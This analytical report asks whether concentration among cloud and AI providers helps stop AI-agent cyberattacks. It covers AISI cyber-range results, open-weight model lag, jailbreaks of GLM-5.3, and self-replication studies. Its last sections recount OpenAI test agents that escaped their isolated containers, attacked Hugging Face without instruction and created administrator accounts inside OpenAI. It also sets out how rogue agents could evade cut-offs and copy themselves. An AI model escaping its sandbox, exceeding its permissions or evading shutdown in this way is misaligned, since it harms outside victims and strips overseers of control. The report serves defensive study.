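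Hofmeyr and colleagues tested a related idea by simulating an internet of 10,000 networks, each with a share of infected computers. Some networks filtered out 20% of the hostile traffic visible to them. Hostile traffic fell more when the 20 largest networks (0.2% of the total) did the filtering than when 3,000 randomly chosen networks did. The large networks were most useful when they also filtered traffic passing through on its way elsewhere, which was 2.7 times as effective as filtering what their own customers sent.

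The benefit depended on most of the large networks taking part. Hostile traffic fell by 30% when all of them took part, by 27% when 80% did, and by 21% when 60% did. The policy therefore loses only some of its effect if a few networks stay out, but it is much weaker if a large country's companies do.

The simulation supports the idea of organising a small group of companies, but it concerns networks that carry traffic, not companies that rent out machines. The 20% filtering rate was an assumption based on thin evidence, and Hofmeyr and colleagues warned that inspecting traffic in detail may be infeasible at the speeds of the largest networks. A 30% reduction would help against spam or a flood of junk traffic, but it would barely hinder an agent that needs only one working connection to its target.

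Another simulation blocked all traffic from badly infected networks. If users could tolerate losing about 5% of legitimate traffic, the best policy was to exempt the 20 largest networks from the block. This supports the idea that attackers benefit from hiding inside a large provider's network.

Farrell and Newman note that their theory probably doesn't apply to commodities with many suppliers and no need for a shared network, which is the main objection to treating clouds as chokepoints. A bank needs SWIFT because the other banks use it, but an attacker loses little by avoiding AWS, since a staging machine from a small host can reach the same victims. The theory fits better where there are few substitutes. An attacker who needs the most capable model may have only a few companies to choose from, and the company running the content delivery network in front of a victim's website can see the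 traffic wherever the attacker rented the machines.

### Replacement

Cutting off one machine achieves little if the attacker gets another an hour later. The number of machines an attacker holds, once it has settled down, is the number acquired per day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts:

*N* = *λT*

By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of machines an attacker holds equals the number acquired per day multiplied by the average number of days each is kept. An attacker who acquires 50 machines a day and keeps each for four days holds 50 × 4 = 200. If providers shorten the average life to six hours, the number falls to 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, and the attacker would have to acquire 800 machines a day to get back to 200.

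Geer used the same formula in 2005 to estimate how many personal computers criminals controlled. Attackers were reportedly capturing 30,000 a day, and Geer assumed that owners took 100 days to repair them, which gives 3 million. Geer gave this as 15% of the world's 200 million computers, but it is 1.5%, an error that doesn't affect the method. Under the formula, halving the repair time would have reduced the total as much as halving the number of daily infections.

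Spreading machines over several providers changes the result, because the attacker can favour whichever provider is slowest to act. The attacker acquires 50 machines a day in every row of the table.

| Source of the machines | Average life | Machines held |
|---|---|---|
| One slow provider | 4 days | 200 |
| One fast provider | 6 hours | 12.5 |
| Four providers equally, of which one is fast | 6 hours at one, 4 days at three | 153 |
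| The same four, after the attacker abandons the fast one | 4 days | 200 |
| 40 a day from fast providers, and 10 a day from a slow host with no more to sell | 6 hours and 4 days | 50 |

If one provider gets faster at cutting off attackers, the attacker can keep as many machines as before by moving to slower providers with enough spare capacity. In the last row, fast providers supply most of the machines and the slow host has little spare capacity, so the attacker holds a quarter as many machines as at the start. Concentration helps defenders here if the large providers are fast and the capacity outside them is small or hard to obtain.

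Spreading machines across providers also protects an attacker against sudden losses. A provider that recognises all of the attacker's accounts at once can remove 200 machines if it hosts all of them, but only 50 if the attacker has divided them equally among four providers. However, spreading them also gives more companies a chance to notice the attacker. If each of the four independently has a 10% chance of noticing on a given day, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. This higher chance of detection matters only if the provider that notices tells the others.

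A cut-off protects the victims only if it comes before the attack reaches its goal, however few machines the attacker has left afterwards. If the goal takes 600 machine-hours of work, an attacker with 200 machines finishes in three hours, while one with 12.5 machines needs two days, which gives the victims time to respond. But an attacker can acquire machines in advance and leave them idle. If providers notice only hostile activity, the six hours before the cut-off start when the attack does, and an attacker with 200 idle machines finishes in half that time.

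At the other extreme, a spying operation that needs five machines for a year can continue even if providers cut off each machine within six hours, as long as it can keep replacing the machines and resuming its work. Faster cut-offs should therefore help most against attacks that need many machines for longer than the providers' response time.

The formula treats the rate of acquisition as fixed, but attackers respond to losses, as the proxy operators did when they bought capacity from competitors after Google's action against IPIDEA. If an attacker doubles the rate of acquisition whenever providers halve the average life, the number of machines stays the same, although this costs more and the faster sign-ups are easier to notice. The average life also doesn't account for how important each machine is. Losing one command-and-control server may do more damage to an attack than losing fifty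 staging machines.

Agents could also acquire machines themselves, at a rate that would grow with the number they already held. If they use each machine to obtain *b* new ones a day and each lasts *T* days, the number of machines grows when *bT* is greater than 1 and shrinks when it is less. At half a new machine a day and a life of four days, each machine yields two more, and the total doubles roughly every three days. With a life of six hours, each yields only an eighth of a machine, and the total falls toward zero. Providers could cause this decline without catching every machine at once, but they would have to act quickly nearly everywhere the agents could go.

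### Agents that acquire computing power without permission

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described such a population in a 2024 threat model called rogue replication. In it, agents outside anyone's control earn money, perhaps through fraud, spend it on computing power, run more copies of themselves and hide from the authorities. METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. They suggested that agents could use shell companies to pass identity checks, buy gaming chips from shops, and spread themselves over many small hidden clusters. The researchers disagreed about how important the threat was.

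*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) had started a public argument about the same idea some months before. Segerie reduced the idea to income, arguing that if a chip costs $1 an hour to rent and an agent can reliably earn more than that, the agent can pay for itself and then for copies. Segerie thought that even restarting every machine at AWS and its competitors would not eliminate such agents, because people could download the model and launch it again, or copies could lie dormant on private computers.

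The rent depends on the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts it at $1–2 an hour for a small open-weight model on one chip, and $5–8 an hour for a larger one on two. An agent would have to earn $24–48 a day to keep the small model running, or $120–192 for the larger one, before it could save anything for a copy. The most capable models need far more chips. A single copy of a model with 5 terabytes of parameters would fill about eight servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte chips. An intruder would also have to steal the parameters first.

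Sceptics of the threat model reply that rogue agents would have to operate on the margins of society, with much less computing power than the leading AI companies and with people constantly trying to shut them down. The more agents there were, the easier they would be to find. Some sceptics think paying for computing is the easiest step to stop. Online fraud is hard to prevent, but the companies that rent out chips are identifiable and can ask who their customers are, and a buyer who spends millions of dollars attracts attention. Payment companies could also refuse to serve the buyer.

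People who take the threat more seriously reply that renting chips required very little identification in 2024. One participant in the debate had just rented three eight-chip servers without any identity check. Agents could also recruit people to buy chips for them or to set up companies that look like AI start-ups, and a provider might hesitate to expel a paying customer who had broken no law. They claim only that it would be difficult to shut down every rogue agent, and don't expect such agents to obtain even 5% of the world's AI chips.

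Both sides could be right, since a defender may be able to keep a hidden population small without being able to eliminate it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) makes a similar calculation for secret AI training runs that break a treaty. If there were 13 hidden sites with 16 chips each, inspectors would need to make about 24,000 inspections a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. If there were 1,313 such sites, 267 inspections a year would be enough. A large population is much easier to detect than a small one, although finding one site needn't lead inspectors to the rest. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a hidden site whenever they visit it.

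Nobody is clearly in charge of finding the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once agents have spread across many organisations' systems, no party has the authority to shut them all down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run on many.

The dispute over complete eradication matters less for a cyberattack with human organisers than for METR's scenario. The organisers need enough machines only until the attack is finished, and they can pay for them from other income, so their agents don't have to survive for years or support themselves. Stricter payment checks would make it harder for the organisers to rent hundreds of chips openly, but would do much less against agents running in hijacked accounts.

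## Controlled tests of what AI agents can do and what it costs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range without human help in every run they completed. The median run by the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $168.

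### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find, and it follows many recommended security practices, so a model has to find a mistake that the builders didn't know they had made.

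| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All 12 runs succeeded, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. More importantly, every run was against the same network, so the results are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against others.

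Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The lack of defenders probably matters most, since a company with a competent security team has a fair chance of noticing an intruder within 15 hours.

Even so, progress has been fast. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a weakly defended network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. That version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

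The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current, real software and devices. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at 59% of long, multi-stage attacks, up from 27% for Sol. But the two models evaded detection at almost the same rate, 52% and 51%. If that rate carried over to real attacks, five in a row would go unnoticed about 4% of the time. An operation with thousands of victims would therefore have to finish before anyone acted on the first warnings.

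OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating. Irregular's results fit it less well, because GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The two sets of results may differ because a whole company network gives an attacker more places to find a mistake than a single well-protected device does.

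### The cost of attacking 10,000 networks

At $168 each, runs against 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $1.68 million, or about 0.0013% of the $129 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026. No provider would notice this amount in its total sales. If the attacker used many accounts, individual bills might not look strange either, because $168 over 15.4 hours is about $11 an hour, which an honest customer might spend on programming agents.

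The attack would be easier to see if all 10,000 agents worked at once, because they would use about $109,000 of inference an hour. That is 0.14% of the roughly $76 million an hour that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, and about 4% of the roughly $2.7 million an hour that Gartner forecasts for spending on rented inference machines in 2026. These comparisons are rough, since the $168 is a price for using the model and the forecast covers only rented machines. A model provider might still notice a jump of that size, but it would have to distinguish the attack from a large customer starting a new project.

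An attacker could avoid the jump by spreading the runs over three months, but the early victims would then have time to warn the others. Either way, the amount of computing used is a poor sign of an attack.

Attacking a real network could cost more than $168, which covers use of the model but not staging machines, network addresses or the work of choosing victims. An attacker would also have to get around the safeguards that AISI switched off, and would pay for failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each compromised network would cost $1,680 in inference, and 10,000 of them would cost $16.8 million. A government or a rich criminal group could afford that, and it would be only 0.01% of a quarter's cloud spending. But the attacker would have to make 100,000 attempts, and any of the 90,000 failures could alert someone.

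Costs may also be lower, because many organisations have weaker defences than Zero Energy and an attacker with a stolen account pays nothing for the model. Prices are also falling. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% below that of GPT-6 Astra.

An attack can also cost less per victim when the victims use the same software. Epoch AI, a research group, had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 per release. An attacker would pay that once per release, however many people used it, so for 10,000 victims it would come to 10 cents each, plus the cost of reaching them.

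### How far behind open-weight models are

A model provider can stop attackers who need the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra by cutting off their access, but only until an equally capable model is available to download. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how far open-weight models trail closed ones, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on their index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

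Other estimates are similar or a little shorter. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, only as far as a model nearly seven months older had got. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. But they may be more relevant to large attacks, in which agents must work for hours without help.

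In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October and made downloadable in November, did about as well on three new ranges as a closed model from June. Neither finished AISI's hardest range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the same Kimi model only 93 days behind the leaders in general ability, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. General rankings may therefore understate how far the best open-weight models trail the leaders in cybersecurity.

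The lag can also be expressed in task length. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the leading model could complete tasks about 2.6 times as long (2^(6.5/4.7)) as a model six and a half months behind it could. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend, so the difference may now be larger.

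GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model with the same abilities would be available in May or June 2027. Until then, an attacker who needs that level of skill has to go through a model provider or steal the model. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, so a model one generation behind can fail every time at a task the newer model always completes. The providers' ability to close accounts therefore helps organisations with strong defences for some months. It helps weakly defended organisations less, because attackers can probably break into them with models that are already downloadable.

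Open-weight developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this offers little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers got similar results with Kimi K3. When AISI and its American counterpart tested that model together, its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, The Decoder reported. An attacker can also remove the refusal training from a downloaded model altogether.

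### The hardware an open-weight model needs

An attacker who downloads a model still needs chips with enough memory to hold it. The minimum memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the memory each one takes. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a billion parameters need one gigabyte. Many people compress models to 4 bits per parameter, which halves the memory but somewhat reduces quality. The table shows the result for three published model sizes and data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

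| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Chips needed (8 bits / 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 / 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 122 GB | 61 GB | 2 / 1 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 13 / 7 |

Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight, so a trillion-parameter model fits on one server at 4 bits per parameter and on two at 8 bits. The remaining memory holds the text each agent is working on. Newer models may be larger. One with three trillion parameters would need 19 chips at 4 bits, and therefore three servers.

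One copy of a model can serve many agents at once, because each agent spends much of its time waiting for its tools. The number depends on the model and on how much text each agent has to keep in memory. If one server can support 50 agents, 10,000 simultaneous agents would need 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $4,800 an hour, or about $74,000 for 15.4 hours. If a server could support only ten agents, the attack would need 8,000 chips and cost about $370,000. An attacker could also run the agents in ten groups of 1,000, one after another, which would require a tenth as many chips for ten times as long.

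AISI's tests also suggest that open-weight models are cheap to run. An attempt at a range using 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) cost about $85 with two older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model made less progress, so the cost of a successful attack may differ less.

Getting approval for 1,600 chips may be harder than paying for them, so the attacker might have to spread the order over many providers, wait longer, or use hijacked accounts with large quotas. For an attacker who doesn't depend on a model provider, this need for approval is where concentration among cloud providers is most likely to be a hindrance. But the protection may not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the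 leading models within a year. An attacker willing to wait that long could run at least a modest number of agents without a cloud provider's chips.

### Whether agents can rent machines and copy themselves

An agent that can obtain its own machines needs less work from its organisers and could keep running without them, as in METR's rogue replication scenario. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on the skills this would take: acquiring resources, copying a model's parameters out of a protected system, setting the copy up on new machines, and keeping it running. The models could rent and start machines at cloud providers, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks and to keep copies running reliably. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families.

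That model is nearly two years old, so its trouble with identity checks is poor evidence about current agents. Human organisers could also get past the checks for the agents.

In May 2026, the US group Palisade Research published a more direct test, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a vulnerable machine on a test network, install a model on it, and start a new agent there with the same tools and instructions. Agents running open-weight models copied themselves. Closed models such as Claude can't access their own parameters, so they installed a Qwen model instead, according to The Decoder.

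| Agent | What it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |

Each copy could then attack another machine and make a further copy. For the number of copies to grow at a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to attack at least four machines as vulnerable as those in the test. At 6%, it would have to attack 17. Claude's 81% success rate applies only to the first step, because its copies are Qwen agents and succeed at Qwen's rate. Anthropic could cut off the original agent, but that wouldn't stop the copies. Similarly, shutting down one infected computer isn't enough if the agent has already copied itself to others (Euronews, 2026).

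Real networks would be much less favourable to the agent. Palisade's researchers chose machines that had known weaknesses and could run the copy. The smaller Qwen model needs only one A100, but few ordinary office computers have a chip like that. If one vulnerable machine in 100 had a suitable chip, an agent with a 33% success rate would need to attack about 300 vulnerable machines to gain one copy. Many of the suitable chips are in cloud data centres, where the provider can switch them off. An agent could avoid needing more of these chips by leaving the model where it is and using the new machines only for staging, but then cutting off that one model would stop all of them.

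Outside experts were cautious about the study. O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that malware has been copying itself for decades, but that nobody was known to have used a locally run language model to do this outside a test. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known methods. The study measured whether models can copy themselves when told to, and a criminal could give them that instruction.

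The most useful test for the question of concentration would give agents a budget and let them try to rent machines from several real cloud providers. The testers could count how many machines the agents obtained each day and how long they kept them, the two factors in Little's law. Public results of this kind are hard to find. RepliBench covers the steps of renting a machine but doesn't test agents against a provider's fraud team over a long period. Zero Energy simulates one company's network, so it is poor evidence on whether agents could break into a hyperscaler's control plane.

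### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use these models too, and some get access earlier. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, everyone else got access to a model with similar strengths, GLM-5.3. The defenders' work leaves attackers with fewer weaknesses only to the extent that software makers fixed the vulnerabilities and users installed the fixes, and the count of vulnerabilities found doesn't measure either.

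Open-weight models also help defenders who can't get access to the best closed ones. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt in a week the way a ransomware group can.

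Delangue and Papadatos could both be right about different defenders. A large cloud provider, which can run the best models continuously, is well placed to do what Delangue describes. A hospital that manages its own servers is in the position Papadatos describes, and might be safer if it moved more of its systems to a provider. Nobody was defending AISI's ranges, so the tests there can't show how much such defences would raise the cost of an attack. A test with a defending agent on the network would help, particularly if it measured how often the agent noticed the intruder within the first few hours.

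The Firefox results suggest that fast repairs will matter as much as fast detection. When a fix becomes public before users have it, an attacker with about $1,000 can use it to find the flaw. A cloud provider can often avoid this delay for systems it runs itself, but customers who manage their own software on rented machines remain exposed until they install each update.

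## Documented attacks run by AI agents, and where they ran

The best-documented attack by AI agents began as a test much like AISI's. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated containers without internet access, but hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Nobody had told them to attack it. Both companies later published detailed timelines, which let outsiders trace the attack from the models' inference to Hugging Face's systems.

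### Where each part of the Hugging Face attack ran

OpenAI ran the inference itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents used an unreleased research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts and messages.

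The agents' tools ran in containers in OpenAI's research environment. From there, the agents could reach the internet only through an internal server meant for downloading software packages, so they looked for better-connected machines elsewhere. Their main staging machine was a container rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. The customer had put an application on the public internet that ran any code submitted to it, without requiring a login. The agents took over this container, but Modal says they did not compromise its platform or affect other customers.

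A know-your-customer check would not have prevented this, because Modal's customer was honest. The activity was also harder to spot than it would have been on most machines, because the application was designed to run strangers' code.

The agents stored tools and stolen data in an account on another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They got in with a password or key that had already leaked on the public web. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had accessed four accounts on four outside services. The agents used one as a relay and staging machine and one for storage, and only read data in the other two.

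For command and control, the agents passed instructions and results through public websites for sharing text and files, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself, rather than setting up their own server. They also used more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that records web requests, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Blocking sites like these would inconvenience many innocent users, and each site's operator saw only a small part of the traffic.

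The attack also continued after the agents lost individual machines. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that many of the agents' working environments lasted only a short time, and that after each loss the agents downloaded their tools again, created a new identity and reconnected. In terms of Little's law, each machine had a short life, but the agents could replace it with almost no effort.

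### How large the attack was

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, mostly from logs on the Modal container, so the true number is probably higher. The first recovered action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. There were 7,677 on 11 July alone, according to noze, or about one every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 failed, but the agents could keep going after thousands of failures because nobody was cutting them off.

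Hugging Face described the attacker as a single agent or agent system. OpenAI's technical report refers to many agents but gives no total. The only count comes from Wijk and colleagues, who found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents for its tests, so a small minority took part.

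The count of 700 is an estimate. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, and caught them making errors. The count also includes only agents that used the main message board, though Wijk and colleagues think the board carried nearly all of the relevant communication.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for its users. OpenAI reports that they got from one worker to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They may have taken the decisive step, obtaining a credential with administrative rights over several groups, after about six and a half hours. OpenAI dates the first command on a worker to 16:07 on 11 July, and noze reports that the agents obtained the credential at 22:43.

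These times are reconstructions and don't always agree. In Hugging Face's timeline, for example, the agents were running commands with full control of the Modal container at 04:01 on 9 July, but in OpenAI's they first ran code there at 08:30.

An attack with this many agents would have been expensive for a criminal. The main phase lasted about 21 hours, from the first leak of data from a Hugging Face worker to the early hours of 12 July, when many of the agents stopped. If 700 agents had each cost $11 an hour, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test, the total would have been about $160,000. This estimate is rough because the models were different and agents joined at different times. The total is nearly a thousand times the $168 cost of one successful run against AISI's simulated company. The agents had no reason to save money, and they duplicated a lot of work.

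The damage was small for an intrusion this deep. The agents copied private source code and collected many credentials, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets related to the tests they were trying to pass. They tried twice to enter the main production database and failed. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that the agents only simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud services. An attacker who wanted to cause harm could have used the same access to delete or encrypt data. Because Hugging Face is a shared provider, such an attack could have had many victims.

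### Who cut the agents off, and when

OpenAI could have intervened two weeks before the attack. On 27 June, its monitoring flagged agents scanning its internal network during an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the test and found the agents using the package server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents eventually overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

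| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff decide not to stop an earlier run |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents in the new run reach the internet |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face worker |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
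| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports all work with this family of research models shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its AI tools connected several weak signals and identified an intrusion. But the system didn't mark the alert as critical, so it didn't page the on-call team immediately. The main phase of the attack also fell on a weekend. Staff then shut down the vulnerable service, revoked credentials and asked Modal to lock the agents out of its customer's container. The last recovered action came about 46 hours after the agents' first command on a worker.

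Hugging Face's cut-off protected the company but left the agents running. From 13 to 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If they had been attacking a second outside company, the cut-off would have done little to help it.

The alert on 19 July was about this later activity, not Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. On 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

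OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

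Hugging Face's evidence already included the name of OpenAI's package server and the storage account at Organization 1. If the two companies had compared these details on 17 July, OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents two or three days earlier.

### What control of inference achieved

Few companies will have more control over an attack than OpenAI had over this one. It owned the models and stored the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. It needed nobody's permission to stop the agents, and once it did, they could not continue elsewhere because they had no copy of their own model.

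The unexplained stop of many agents on 12 July also suggests how much such an attack depends on inference. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these agents, because so many stopped at once without having discussed running out of budget. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. But the attack continued after most of the agents had stopped. Those still running went on to collect credentials from workers in four cloud regions and download source code.

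OpenAI had nearly complete power to stop the agents, but this didn't protect Hugging Face because OpenAI learned of the attack too late. It acted on the same day as the July alert. But in June it had already found agents misusing its network and chosen to let them continue, perhaps because suspicious behaviour is normal in a test of hacking skills.

The agents reached the internet about 88 hours before they ran their first command on a Hugging Face worker. If OpenAI had noticed them at the start and taken the same five and a half hours to respond, it would have stopped them more than three days before the break-in. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models' reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day in advance. It tested the monitoring on an attack it already understood, so the system may do less well against a new one. After the attack, OpenAI also began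 developing tools to halt its test runs faster.

The case doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a hostile customer, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that check customers' requests for dangerous cyber work. It reports that these filters would have flagged the agents' activity. A criminal would face the filters, but could try to evade them by disguising the work or dividing it among accounts, or avoid them by using an open-weight model.

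### Defenders whose models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse the attack logs, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. It first tried leading models through their providers' services, but the same filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. According to Noze, two of these models were Claude Opus and Fable.

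Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. This also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, on its systems. With the model's help, the company reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the attackers took, because the agents had encoded most of the data. Until investigators decoded the rest, they couldn't know which credentials to replace.

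Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them a version without the cyber filters. The researchers estimate they used about $400,000 worth of inference in six days. A model provider can make exceptions for investigators it trusts, but a victim needs one within hours, probably on a weekend. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. Smaller companies may not have such an arrangement, or enough hardware to run a large open-weight model themselves.

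When a few companies supply the best models, the rules they set to stop attackers also restrict most defenders. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It doesn't conclude that providers should drop their safeguards.

### People attacking through commercial AI services

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic itself noticed an attack that used Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. In November, the company reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions.

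This case is the best evidence among these that a provider can catch hostile customers from their use of its model alone. Each victim could have seen only the attack on itself, whereas Anthropic could see activity against many of them. Detection still came too late for the organisations the group had already entered, and closing an account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. The ten days also reflect a trade-off. If a provider closes the first account straight away, the attacker knows to change the others, but if it waits to find them all, the attacks continue.

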